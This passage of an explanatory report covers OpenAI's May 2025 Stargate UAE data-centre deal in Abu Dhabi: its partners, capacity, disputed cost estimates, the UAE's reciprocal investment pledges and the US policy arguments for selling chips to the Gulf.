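# OpenAI's May 2025 announcements: the UAE data centre and the device with Jony Ive

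## What OpenAI announced in May 2025, and who was involved

In May 2025 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, announced two large ventures. On 21 May it said it would take over io, the hardware start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, and develop AI devices with him. On 22 May it joined five other companies in a plan for a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

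OpenAI's notice of the Abu Dhabi deal, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, describes a computing cluster of 1 gigawatt (GW), of which OpenAI expected 200 megawatts (MW) to go live in 2026. The cluster is to occupy part of a 5 GW campus that the American and Emirati governments had unveiled a week before. OpenAI gave no price for the project. Some accounts put it at $500 billion, which is the figure for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States. The magazine *Success*, for instance, wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had confirmed the company's involvement in a "colossal $500 billion AI data center project" in Abu Dhabi.

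### What a gigawatt of data centre means

An AI data centre is a set of buildings full of specialised computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links they need. The computers contain AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. AI companies use them to train models, which means adjusting billions of numbers inside a program over weeks or months until it predicts its training data well. They also use them to run the finished models, which takes more computing power as the number of users and questions grows.

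OpenAI had already blamed a shortage of computing capacity for delays to its products. Rod Solaimani, who leads its policy work in the region, told the Emirates News Agency that the company's talks with UAE officials began in 2023 with the questions of whether there would be enough chips and energy, and which countries could put the technology to use (WAM, 2026).

The industry usually measures a data centre by the electrical power it can draw. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the electricity use of 700,000 homes according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build gigawatt Stargate data center in the UAE* (2025). The full 5 GW campus would need roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, compares it with a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand.

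The number of chips that power can run is less certain. A Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel used an estimate from the analyst firm TrendForce that one of Nvidia's newest 72-chip servers draws about 140 kilowatts. On that basis, 200 MW would run around 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips, and the whole gigawatt about 500,000 chips. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* gives a rule of thumb twice as high, a million top-end GPUs per gigawatt. SiliconANGLE gives 100,000 for the entire gigawatt, which looks like a misreading of the figure for the first 200 MW.

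Electricity is also an imperfect guide to computing power, which the research group Epoch AI measures in "H100-equivalents", a unit based on an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 253,000 of these from the first 200 MW and about two million from the full gigawatt. That is about eight times the computing power for five times the electricity, presumably because the later buildings would receive newer chips.

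### The order of events

OpenAI partnered with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, in 2023, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX took part in an OpenAI funding round in October 2024. Late that year OpenAI was also lobbying the Biden administration, arguing that the US needed data centres of up to 5 GW.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), dated 21 January, describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in computing infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first funders were SoftBank (a Japanese investment group), OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the Emirati investor MGX. Emirati money was therefore already backing the American project four months before OpenAI announced a Stargate in the UAE.

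On 7 May OpenAI extended the idea abroad with a programme called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) offered governments help with data centres in their own countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted for their citizens and a jointly financed start-up fund. Partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase, and the UAE became the first partner two weeks later.

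President Trump arrived in Abu Dhabi on 15 May, during a tour of the Gulf. He and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a 5 GW "UAE-US AI Campus" on a site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with "several US companies", and work was beginning on a first 1 GW data centre. The two governments reserved its computing power for American "hyperscalers", the few companies that run the largest cloud computing services, and for cloud providers they approved. The announcement does not mention OpenAI.

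Within days, *OpenAI, Oracle to Help UAE Develop Massive Data Center* (2025), a Bloomberg article carried by Energy Connects, cited unnamed people who said OpenAI would probably be one of the campus's main anchor tenants. These are the large early customers around whom a developer plans a site. The unnamed people also said that OpenAI had not yet finalised its part and that several firms would share the 5 GW. OpenAI declined to comment.

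The device announcement followed on Wednesday 21 May, the date on Altman and Ive's joint statement, *A letter from Sam & Jony* (2025). Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic (2025) reported a price of $6.5 billion that afternoon in *OpenAI's hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive*. The six companies announced Stargate UAE on Thursday 22 May, at a ceremony in Abu Dhabi with Sheikh Mohamed, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Success wrongly reports that Altman revealed the device a day after confirming the data centre.

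### What each partner does

*Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (SoftBank, 2025), a joint release, describes how the companies divided the work, and other sources provide some of the details it leaves out.

- G42 builds the cluster. It also pays for the construction of the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc, whose account draws on the Wall Street Journal. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls the company. The construction itself falls to G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, one of whose executives described progress on the site in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).
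- OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster. The release does not divide the work between them.
- Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, the most advanced AI servers it sold at the time.
- Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, provides the networking and security, along with software for monitoring the systems.
- SoftBank is a partner without a stated task. In the American Stargate it carries the financial responsibility, but nothing in the release extends that arrangement to Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Masayoshi Son, said only that SoftBank was "proud to support" the project.

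MGX is not on the list, although one of Bloomberg's sources had said it was considering taking part. The companies also did not say who would own the chips. Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner and OpenAI the user. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on press reports to describe a similar division, in which the UAE side supplies land, capital and buildings, while American firms supply and run the models and cloud services.

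### Commitments and intentions

OpenAI called the deal an "agreement". Cisco (2025) described it more exactly as a memorandum of understanding, which its chief executive had signed with the other five companies. Such a document states what the parties intend to do and normally leaves the enforceable terms to later contracts. Consistent with this, Cisco wrote that the memorandum "envisions" a data centre with a "target capacity" of 1 GW.

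Only the first 200 MW had a completion date, the end of 2026, and the companies had not finalised the rest, according to IEEE ComSoc. That 200 MW is 4% of the 5 GW in the headlines.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) reported a signed AI agreement under which the UAE commits to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) described the commitment as one dollar for American AI infrastructure for each dollar the UAE spends on Stargate UAE and the wider campus. The two versions are equivalent only if a gigawatt costs the same in both countries, and neither includes a timetable. The short text that the two governments agreed, published in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework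 on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), sets only one deadline, which is to set up a working group within 30 days.

In the American release of 15 May, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, welcomes "today's agreement" and its "strong security guarantees" against the diversion of American technology. In the Emirati version, the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the corresponding quotation begins with "the announcement of the campus" and omits the sentence about guarantees. Those guarantees still had to be negotiated. Axios reported on 22 May that the US government had approved the project, but that approval evidently did not cover the export of the chips, since Chavez wrote in October that Washington had not yet authorised it and that the detailed security conditions remained unresolved.

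Axios reported that the UAE would also secure subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for its entire population. In its own notice, OpenAI said only that the UAE would become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", and did not mention Plus or free subscriptions.

### Three projects with overlapping names

| Project | Announced | Location | Stated scale | Main parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
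| Stargate | 21 January 2025 | United States | $500 billion intended over four years | SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as first funders |
| UAE-US AI Campus | 15 May 2025 | Abu Dhabi | 5 GW planned | G42 as builder; American cloud companies and approved providers as users |
| Stargate UAE | 22 May 2025 | Inside the campus | 1 GW planned, 200 MW of it expected in 2026 | G42 as builder; OpenAI and Oracle as operators |

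OpenAI's naming makes the three easy to confuse. In January, "Stargate" was a company with a $500 billion budget for the United States. By 22 May, OpenAI was using the word for its "AI infrastructure platform" in general, with Abu Dhabi as the first deployment abroad. The $500 billion figure remained associated with the name even after its use extended beyond the United States.

Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, a think tank, mixes up figures from different projects by describing "the UAE's $500 billion Stargate project" as aiming to host 5 GW of data centres. The $500 billion is the budget of the American programme, and 5 GW is the capacity of the whole UAE campus. The part that OpenAI had joined was 1 GW.

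Confusing the cluster with the campus is more common, and people close to the project do it too. On 28 May the UAE's ambassador in Washington described the 5 GW campus as a collaboration between the six companies that had announced only the 1 GW cluster (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The confusion matters most when someone gives a cost. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister put the cost at more than $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reported this as the cost of "the 5-gigawatt Stargate UAE", so readers cannot tell whether it covers one gigawatt or five.

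## What the UAE project costs, and where the $500 billion figure comes from

None of the partners has published a budget for Stargate UAE. Estimates for the 1 GW cluster run from about $20 billion to $38 billion. At the costs per gigawatt that companies and analysts have used since 2024, the whole 5 GW campus would cost between $100 billion and a little over $300 billion. OpenAI has joined only the 1 GW cluster, a fifth of the campus.

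### The origin of the error

*Sam Altman Announces OpenAI's 'Biggest' Milestone With New Pocket-Sized AI Companion* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025) opens with a mention of a $500 billion data centre in Abu Dhabi but gives no source for the figure. The article is about OpenAI's planned device. Success published it on 24 May 2025 and kept the figure when it updated the article that November.

The $500 billion figure can't have come from OpenAI's notice, where the only dollar amount is the $1.4 trillion that the UAE had pledged to invest in the United States across many industries. In *OpenAI Commits to Giant U.A.E. Data Center in Global Expansion*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 22 May, Brown (2025) reported that G42 and OpenAI had disclosed no cost, and added only that similar American projects cost well over $10 billion. Quartz applied the $500 billion figure to the American programme, as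 did SiliconANGLE on 22 May, two days before the Success article.

Other reports used wording that made the mistake easy. Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* said that the president had enlisted OpenAI and "the $500 billion Stargate Project to launch 'Stargate UAE'". The $500 billion is the price of the parent programme, but a hurried reader will take it as the price of Stargate UAE. The article also lists G42 and Cisco among the companies that were to build Trump's American data centres, which suggests that Fox Business had confused the two projects.

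Invezz's *OpenAI and Nvidia back $100B Stargate AI project in UAE* (2025) has a different wrong number in its headline. According to the article's own text, the $100 billion was the first instalment for data centres in the United States. Five months later, TipRanks' *OpenAI's Stargate UAE to Deliver First 200MW in 2026* made a subtler mistake by calling the Abu Dhabi site the UAE "portion" of a $500 billion project. This implies that the $500 billion includes the cost of Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI had announced the whole sum for the United States.

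OpenAI's loose use of the Stargate name made all this more likely. By April 2026, the name had become a "catchall brand" for the company's data-centre plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026).

### The published estimates

The earliest figure is $20 billion, which was OpenAI's estimate for any 1 GW data centre and predates the Abu Dhabi deal. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it will build massive data centers in the UAE* (2025) took it from material OpenAI gave the Biden administration in 2024, when the company was arguing for large data centres in general. Within days, The National's *How Stargate UAE outsizes the world's largest data centres* reported a similar figure for Stargate UAE itself, saying investment would be "in the $20 billion range, according to OpenAI".

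Axios reported a separate $20 billion figure the same day. An unnamed source told it that new Emirati investments through G42 could total that much, with $8 billion to $10 billion going to the Gulf and the same amount to the United States. That would put at most $10 billion into the Abu Dhabi project. Every other estimate of the cost of a gigawatt is higher, so the source may have meant only the first phase, or only G42's share of the cost.

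In January 2026, Cabral gave the UAE AI minister's figure of more than $30 billion as the cost of a 5 GW project. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) gave $30 billion as the cost of the 1 GW cluster.

Reuters is probably right that the $30 billion is for one gigawatt. Cabral describes the figure as 50% above the $20 billion forecast of spring 2025, which was for one gigawatt, so the comparison works only if both figures cover the same capacity. Spread over five gigawatts, $30 billion would be $6 billion per gigawatt, less than a third of OpenAI's 2024 price, at a time when other estimates were rising. The minister also called the campus larger than Monaco, but that doesn't show whether the figure covers one gigawatt or five, because even a fifth of the site would be larger than Monaco.

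Epoch AI published the only independent estimate that breaks the cost down by phase. In November 2026, it projected a capital cost of $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt and $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW.

| Date | Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, published May 2025 | OpenAI, in The New York Times | $20 billion | Any 1 GW data centre |
| May 2025 | Unnamed source, in Axios | $8–10 billion in the Gulf, the same in the US | Emirati investment through G42; capacity not stated |
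| January 2026 | UAE AI minister, in Cabral | More than $30 billion | Reported as 5 GW, more plausibly 1 GW |
| September 2026 | Reuters | $30 billion | 1 GW cluster |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | $37.9 billion | 1 GW cluster, capital cost |

### What five gigawatts would cost

One way to test the $500 billion figure is to estimate the cost of the entire campus, including the 4 GW in which OpenAI has no announced role. That estimate requires a price per gigawatt, and the highest recent one comes from Ohio.

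On 9 June 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to lease a 10 GW campus on federal land in Ohio. Dey (2026) summarised the story for Reuters in *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports*. The campus could cost at least $500 billion at current prices for "chips, labour, power and other inputs", or $50 billion per gigawatt. The target for the American Stargate programme works out at the same rate, at 10 GW for $500 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025).

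The Ohio lease that OpenAI signed in August slightly changed the estimated cost per gigawatt. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that the site will have 10 GW of new power generation but 8 "IT-gigawatts" of computing, meaning power that reaches the computers. If the price is still $500 billion, each gigawatt of computing costs $62.5 billion.

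| Price per GW | Where the rate comes from | Cost of 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | OpenAI's figure from 2024 | $100 billion |
| $30 billion | The UAE minister's figure, read as 1 GW | $150 billion |
| $38 billion | Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE | $190 billion |
| $50 billion | Ohio, counted as 10 GW | $250 billion |
| $62.5 billion | Ohio, counted as 8 GW of computing | $312.5 billion |

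The campus would cost $500 billion only if each gigawatt cost $100 billion, which is twice the rate in the first Ohio report, and it would take ten times the Ohio rate for OpenAI's cluster alone to cost that much.

The Ohio total is also uncertain. The Information reported it as a minimum, citing two people with knowledge of the talks. By August it was being reported as a maximum. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* cites the New York Times for a cost of "as much as $500 billion" and adds that nobody has released an official figure. With the Ohio project, OpenAI's plans now include a second $500 billion project.

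The rates don't all cover the same things. The Ohio figure explicitly includes chips and power. OpenAI's $20 billion and the minister's $30 billion came without a breakdown, so either might leave out the power supply or part of the equipment. Leaving out the power supply would not change the Ohio total much. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026) puts the planned power station at $33 billion and its transmission lines at $4.2 billion, together about 7% of $500 billion. Leaving out the chips would matter much more, because they usually cost more than the buildings they go in.

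These estimates cover only construction. They leave out the yearly costs of staff, electricity and maintenance, and the cost of replacing the chips, which become outdated long before the buildings do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said the Ohio site could go through several generations of his company's hardware. The estimates also exclude the cost of protecting the Abu Dhabi site from attack. Reuters could not establish how much the UAE's revised plans would change the price.

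### Who pays for the site

G42 is paying for the buildings. Who will pay for the chips is the larger question, and the American export approvals suggest that more than one company will buy them.

In October 2025 the US government approved the sale of several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to American customers with projects in the UAE, including Oracle, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg story. In November G42 received clearance for its own chips, with computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). That is about a third of the roughly 100,000 that the first 200 MW could run. Epoch AI's guess that G42 will own the chips fits the November approval better than the October one, though Epoch AI also says the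 buyer may be "G42 and/or Oracle". MGX may buy some as well. In July 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule promising to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

OpenAI looks more like a customer than an investor. A Bloomberg report carried by Energy Connects described it as a likely anchor tenant, and a tenant normally pays for space or computing time while the developer raises the money to build. None of the announcements states how much capacity OpenAI must take in Abu Dhabi, for how long or at what price. They also don't state whether Oracle will buy computers and rent them to OpenAI, although Oracle already provides OpenAI with computing through its cloud service at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

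The Ohio deal gives an idea of the missing terms. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build and own the Ohio campus, and OpenAI has signed a lease (for 20 years according to SiliconANGLE and Nelson, ten according to Axios). Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments under certain conditions. The Information reported that OpenAI would start paying only once the site is running. If the Abu Dhabi deal follows the same pattern, the Emirati side will pay most of the early cost and OpenAI will pay later, out of revenue. But this is an inference, and OpenAI may have negotiated different terms.

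### How reciprocal investment should work

The UAE has promised to match what it builds at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. This promise has been stated both as matching dollars and as matching capacity, which can require quite different sums.

OpenAI told the New York Times that the matching would be in dollars and that G42 "and its partners" would do it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the matching would be in capacity, in a post that Brown quotes.

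Suppose the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi costs $30 billion and a gigawatt in the United States costs $50 billion. Under the dollar rule, the Emirati side owes $30 billion. Under the capacity rule, it has to help bring about a $50 billion project, but its own contribution might be much smaller. The White House's wording lets the UAE "invest in, build, or finance" the American sites and sets no minimum share, so a minority stake or a loan could count.

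If Oracle buys some of the chips for Abu Dhabi, the dollar rule doesn't make clear whether they count as spending by one of G42's partners, which G42 and the others would have to match, or as American money, which they would not. Chips are so much of the cost that the answer could change the bill by many billions of dollars.

The sources also differ on where the money would go. In its notice, OpenAI promised Emirati investment in "U.S. Stargate infrastructure", from which OpenAI would benefit directly. Axios reported that the money would go to American AI infrastructure in general, with Stargate as one possible recipient. The US Department of Commerce (2025) was vaguer still, describing a consortium, led by G42, that would invest in the UAE "and globally, including in the US".

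For a time, Washington could enforce the promise by holding back chips. A US official told Bloomberg that the October 2025 licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans for a reciprocal amount of investment. The July 2026 rule made this kind of enforcement harder by allowing the UAE government and a list of approved companies to receive advanced AI chips without individual licences. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Department will judge their applications on national security, foreign policy and their record of complying with export rules. Matching investment is not among the criteria, although the rule's summary includes the phrase "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". Washington could still amend the list if the UAE did not invest as promised, but that would be a less targeted response than delaying a shipment.

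### Whether the matching money has arrived

The most relevant figure dates from June 2026, when officials at a meeting of the US-UAE Business Council, a trade group, said that the UAE and its partners had committed to building 5.7 GW of new computing capacity in the United States, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE 'ahead of schedule' to invest $1.4 trillion in US* (2026). If all of it is built, it would exceed the 5 GW planned in Abu Dhabi and satisfy the promise as measured by capacity. The article doesn't give the UAE's share of the commitment or the amount under construction. At the Ohio rate of $50 billion per gigawatt, 5.7 GW would cost $285 billion.

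The same council also gives a dollar total, which is harder to interpret. Khaleej Times reports that the UAE "invested over $100 billion" in the United States in a year. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's money man pledges accelerated US investment* reports that the UAE "announced" more than $100 billion of investment and trade deals over about the same period. The second claim is much weaker, because companies can announce a deal years before they pay for it, and a trade deal may be a purchase of goods. The total also includes healthcare and manufacturing, so it doesn't measure spending on data centres.

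Some Emirati investments in American AI have gone ahead. Semafor lists MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (three American AI developers), and its part in a group led by the investment firm BlackRock that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, in a deal valued at $40 billion. G42 has expanded its own data centres in the United States. Little of this investment clearly matches anything in Abu Dhabi. MGX's share is only part of the $40 billion, and buying an existing company doesn't in itself add capacity. MGX's investment in the American Stargate also predates the promise, so counting it as reciprocal would credit the UAE for something it was already doing.

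Officials often answer questions about the matching money by citing the $1.4 trillion pledge, which is separate and much broader. The UAE made it in 2025, before the campus deal, and the White House fact sheet on Trump's visit calls it "previously committed". It runs for ten years and covers energy, manufacturing, aviation, infrastructure and healthcare as well as AI. The $200 billion of deals that Trump announced in Abu Dhabi is a separate total for commercial agreements in both directions. The July rule gives another figure, over $1 trillion, for Emirati direct investment in the United States, but doesn't separate new money from old.

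Even the broad pledge is difficult to check. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over ten years is $140 billion a year, more than the council's figure of about $100 billion. The UAE nevertheless reports that it is ahead of its first-year targets, which may well be true if the targets start low and rise. The UAE's ambassador repeated the claim in October 2026 without disclosing the targets or an itemised total, according to EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026). A fuller account seems to exist, since Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the Emirati official in charge of the economic framework, went through a progress report with the US commerce secretary in June. The UAE Embassy's notice of the meeting, *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), gives no investment sums from the report.

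## The case for building in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI backed the project because it needed computing power and customers. The Trump administration backed it because it wanted the Gulf states to build on American rather than Chinese technology, and the Emirati government did so because it wanted an industry to follow oil.

### What OpenAI hoped to gain

A company short of computing power needs land, money and electricity, and in 2025 the Gulf had plenty of each. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) made this argument in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that American power grids were reaching their physical limits, and that Europe couldn't relieve the shortage because it also lacked power and was slow to grant permits. Gulf investors could also raise money more cheaply than the big American cloud companies, whose finance chiefs were wary of speculative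 building.

Altman was still making the energy part of this argument in November 2026, when he named energy as the biggest challenge, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC partners with OpenAI and G42 to revolutionize energy sector with AI* (2026). He was at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, so the answer suited his audience.

The argument depends on power being scarcer than chips. If chips are scarcer, every chip installed in Abu Dhabi is one fewer for American sites, and the project only moves computing power from one country to another. Patel and colleagues thought Western buyers would benefit on balance. They reported that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

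OpenAI also cited the location, saying in its notice that the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles (3,200 km), "reaching up to half the world's population". That looks too high. Half the world is about four billion people, and India and Pakistan, by far the largest populations in range, have about 1.7 billion between them. Nearly all of China and all of Southeast Asia are out of range.

Being close to users matters less for a chatbot than for some other services. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so the round trip to a user 2,000 miles away takes roughly 32 milliseconds, while a chatbot often takes seconds to write its answer. A better reason to build locally is probably that some governments and companies want their data processed inside the country.

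The UAE is also a source of money for OpenAI. In October 2025, MGX bought OpenAI shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, a sum unrelated to the Stargate budget (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). A year later, regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI didn't offer this funding as a reason for the data centre, but it gives the company a reason to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi.

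### "Democratic rails"

OpenAI also made a political argument. When it launched OpenAI for Countries, it offered to help countries that wanted to build on "democratic AI rails", as an alternative to authoritarian versions of the technology. It said democratic AI meant, for example, that people can choose how they use and direct AI, that governments don't use it to amass control, and that companies compete in a free market.

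Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was the main advocate of this idea. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*, he argued that the world would soon have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that OpenAI had limited time to influence the choice. In a letter published that June, Lehane (2025) urged the US and its allies to use other countries' interest in AI infrastructure to spread AI built on democratic principles.

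On the day of the Abu Dhabi announcement, he said "U.S." instead of "democratic". He told Axios that OpenAI wanted to bring as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails", and that only two countries could build AI systems at this scale. "American" is easier to defend than "democratic" because the UAE is a monarchy and its national security adviser controls the company building the cluster. Lehane's argument is strongest as a claim about suppliers. If the only choices are American and Chinese, a country that picks American models and chips gets its technology from companies that answer to a democratic government.

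The plan also had a commercial side. In *OpenAI's Stargate plans to sell 'democratic AI' to the world*, Goldman quotes Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, who compared OpenAI's strategy with how Amazon, Microsoft and Google spread their cloud services. Those companies gave customers generous credits, and the customers then found it hard to leave.

### What became of OpenAI for Countries

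Eleven countries had signed up for the programme by January 2026, according to *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, but few of the deals resembled the one in Abu Dhabi. Estonia was putting an education version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools, and South Korea was discussing a warning system for floods and other water disasters. Norway and the UAE are the only countries where the story describes OpenAI working with other companies to build data centres, with OpenAI as the first customer.

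OpenAI also planned a smaller site in Britain. It said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs there in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could power roughly 100,000.

The programme has since moved further from construction. In January 2026 OpenAI announced new work on education, health, skills training, disaster response, cybersecurity and start-ups. George Osborne, a former British finance minister whom OpenAI had hired in December to run the programme, was by then pitching it to governments at Davos. The November 2026 agreement with Chile covers training for civil servants and help for start-ups. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that the agreement is non-binding and specifies no investment.

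OpenAI therefore passed its first target of ten projects, but most of these are partnerships that don't require a large data centre. OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as a model for other countries to copy, but it has had limited success in that role so far.

### The Trump administration's argument

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the administration's case most often. "If we reject them, we're going to drive them into the arms of China," he said of the Gulf states in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. He warned of a "Huawei Belt and Road", after the Chinese maker of AI chips and network equipment and China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

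1. The Gulf states have the money and the will to build large AI data centres, whatever Washington decides.
2. If Washington refuses to sell them chips, China can and will sell them chips instead.
3. A country that builds on one side's chips, cloud services and models comes to depend on them and is slow to switch.
4. Washington can attach conditions to its chips, including security guarantees and investment in the United States.
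5. Washington should therefore sell, on those conditions.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote in a post quoted by The National (2025) that the deals would "help lock-in the American tech stack in the region". The "stack" is everything from the chips up to the models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stressed that American companies would run the Emirati data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region, as Sun (2025) reported. Sacks said he wanted the Gulf states to be "the piggy bank for US AI".

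Some former Biden administration officials agreed. Amos Hochstein, its energy envoy, argued that the US had never managed to restrict technology and should court allies who might otherwise turn to China, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Brett McGurk, the administration's former Middle East coordinator, doubted that the US could win the AI race without partners who had capital and energy and would reinvest "dollar for dollar" in America. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes him among its supporting experts. By then he was an adviser to Cisco, one of the six companies in Stargate UAE.

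The case depends mainly on the second premise, about Chinese chips. If China has few chips to spare, an American refusal would leave the UAE with a smaller data centre or a longer wait, and Washington could hold out for better terms or keep the chips at home. The argument from capital and energy would still hold, since it doesn't involve China, but the case would no longer be urgent.

### Could China have supplied the UAE?

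China probably could not have supplied AI chips at anything like this scale in 2025. The best evidence comes from Patel and colleagues, who favoured the deals. They wrote in May 2025 that Huawei did not have the capacity to sell its Ascend AI chips outside China. They added that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made most of the Ascend dies (the silicon at the heart of the chips), through orders from what they called a shell company, so even Huawei's existing supply had depended on a foreign factory. ChinaTalk, which opposed Sacks's position, concluded that China was so short of AI chips that each one it exported would leave one fewer for its own companies.

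Washington had also made Chinese chips riskier to buy. In the week of Trump's visit, the Commerce Department issued guidance that treated the use of Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a breach of American export controls.

Patel and colleagues nevertheless counted Huawei's weakness as a reason to sell. If American chips fill the Gulf's data centres now, the market will already be taken when Huawei has chips to export. This argument is better than Sacks's because it holds even if China can't deliver today, but it depends on Huawei catching up fairly soon and on customers staying with Nvidia once they have a choice.

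The evidence for 2026 is thinner and mostly indirect. The UAE announced its first delivery of advanced American chips for the campus in May 2026, almost a year after the deal. If China could have supplied large numbers of comparable chips immediately, Abu Dhabi would have had a good reason to buy some, or at least to threaten to. It appears to have waited instead. It may have had no real alternative, but it may also have thought Nvidia's chips were worth waiting for, or that buying from Huawei would mean losing access to the American ones.

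In March 2026 Sacks called the decision to sell to the UAE a turning point in making American technology the dominant standard (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). Even if he is right about the result, that doesn't show what China would have supplied if Washington had refused.

China is a much more serious competitor in other parts of the stack. The Emirati government-services platform TAMM runs on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download. Huawei was an important supplier to G42 until the US government forced G42 to divest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

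That last example also counts against Sacks's prediction that refusing the Gulf states would push them towards China, because American pressure on G42 had the opposite effect. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy describes the Emiratis as accepting some distance from China in exchange for American technology. This suggests that Washington had a good deal of bargaining power, which supports selling with conditions and weakens the claim that it had to sell quickly.

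### What the UAE wants

Emirati officials present AI as the successor to oil. The fullest recent statement of this view is a speech that the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, gave in Washington in May 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2026, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*). "The UAE is all in on American tech," he said. "We are not hedging." He linked that choice to the UAE's departure from OPEC, the oil exporters' group, after nearly 60 years. He argued that OPEC was for states that depended on oil, whereas less than a quarter of the UAE's GDP now comes from energy.

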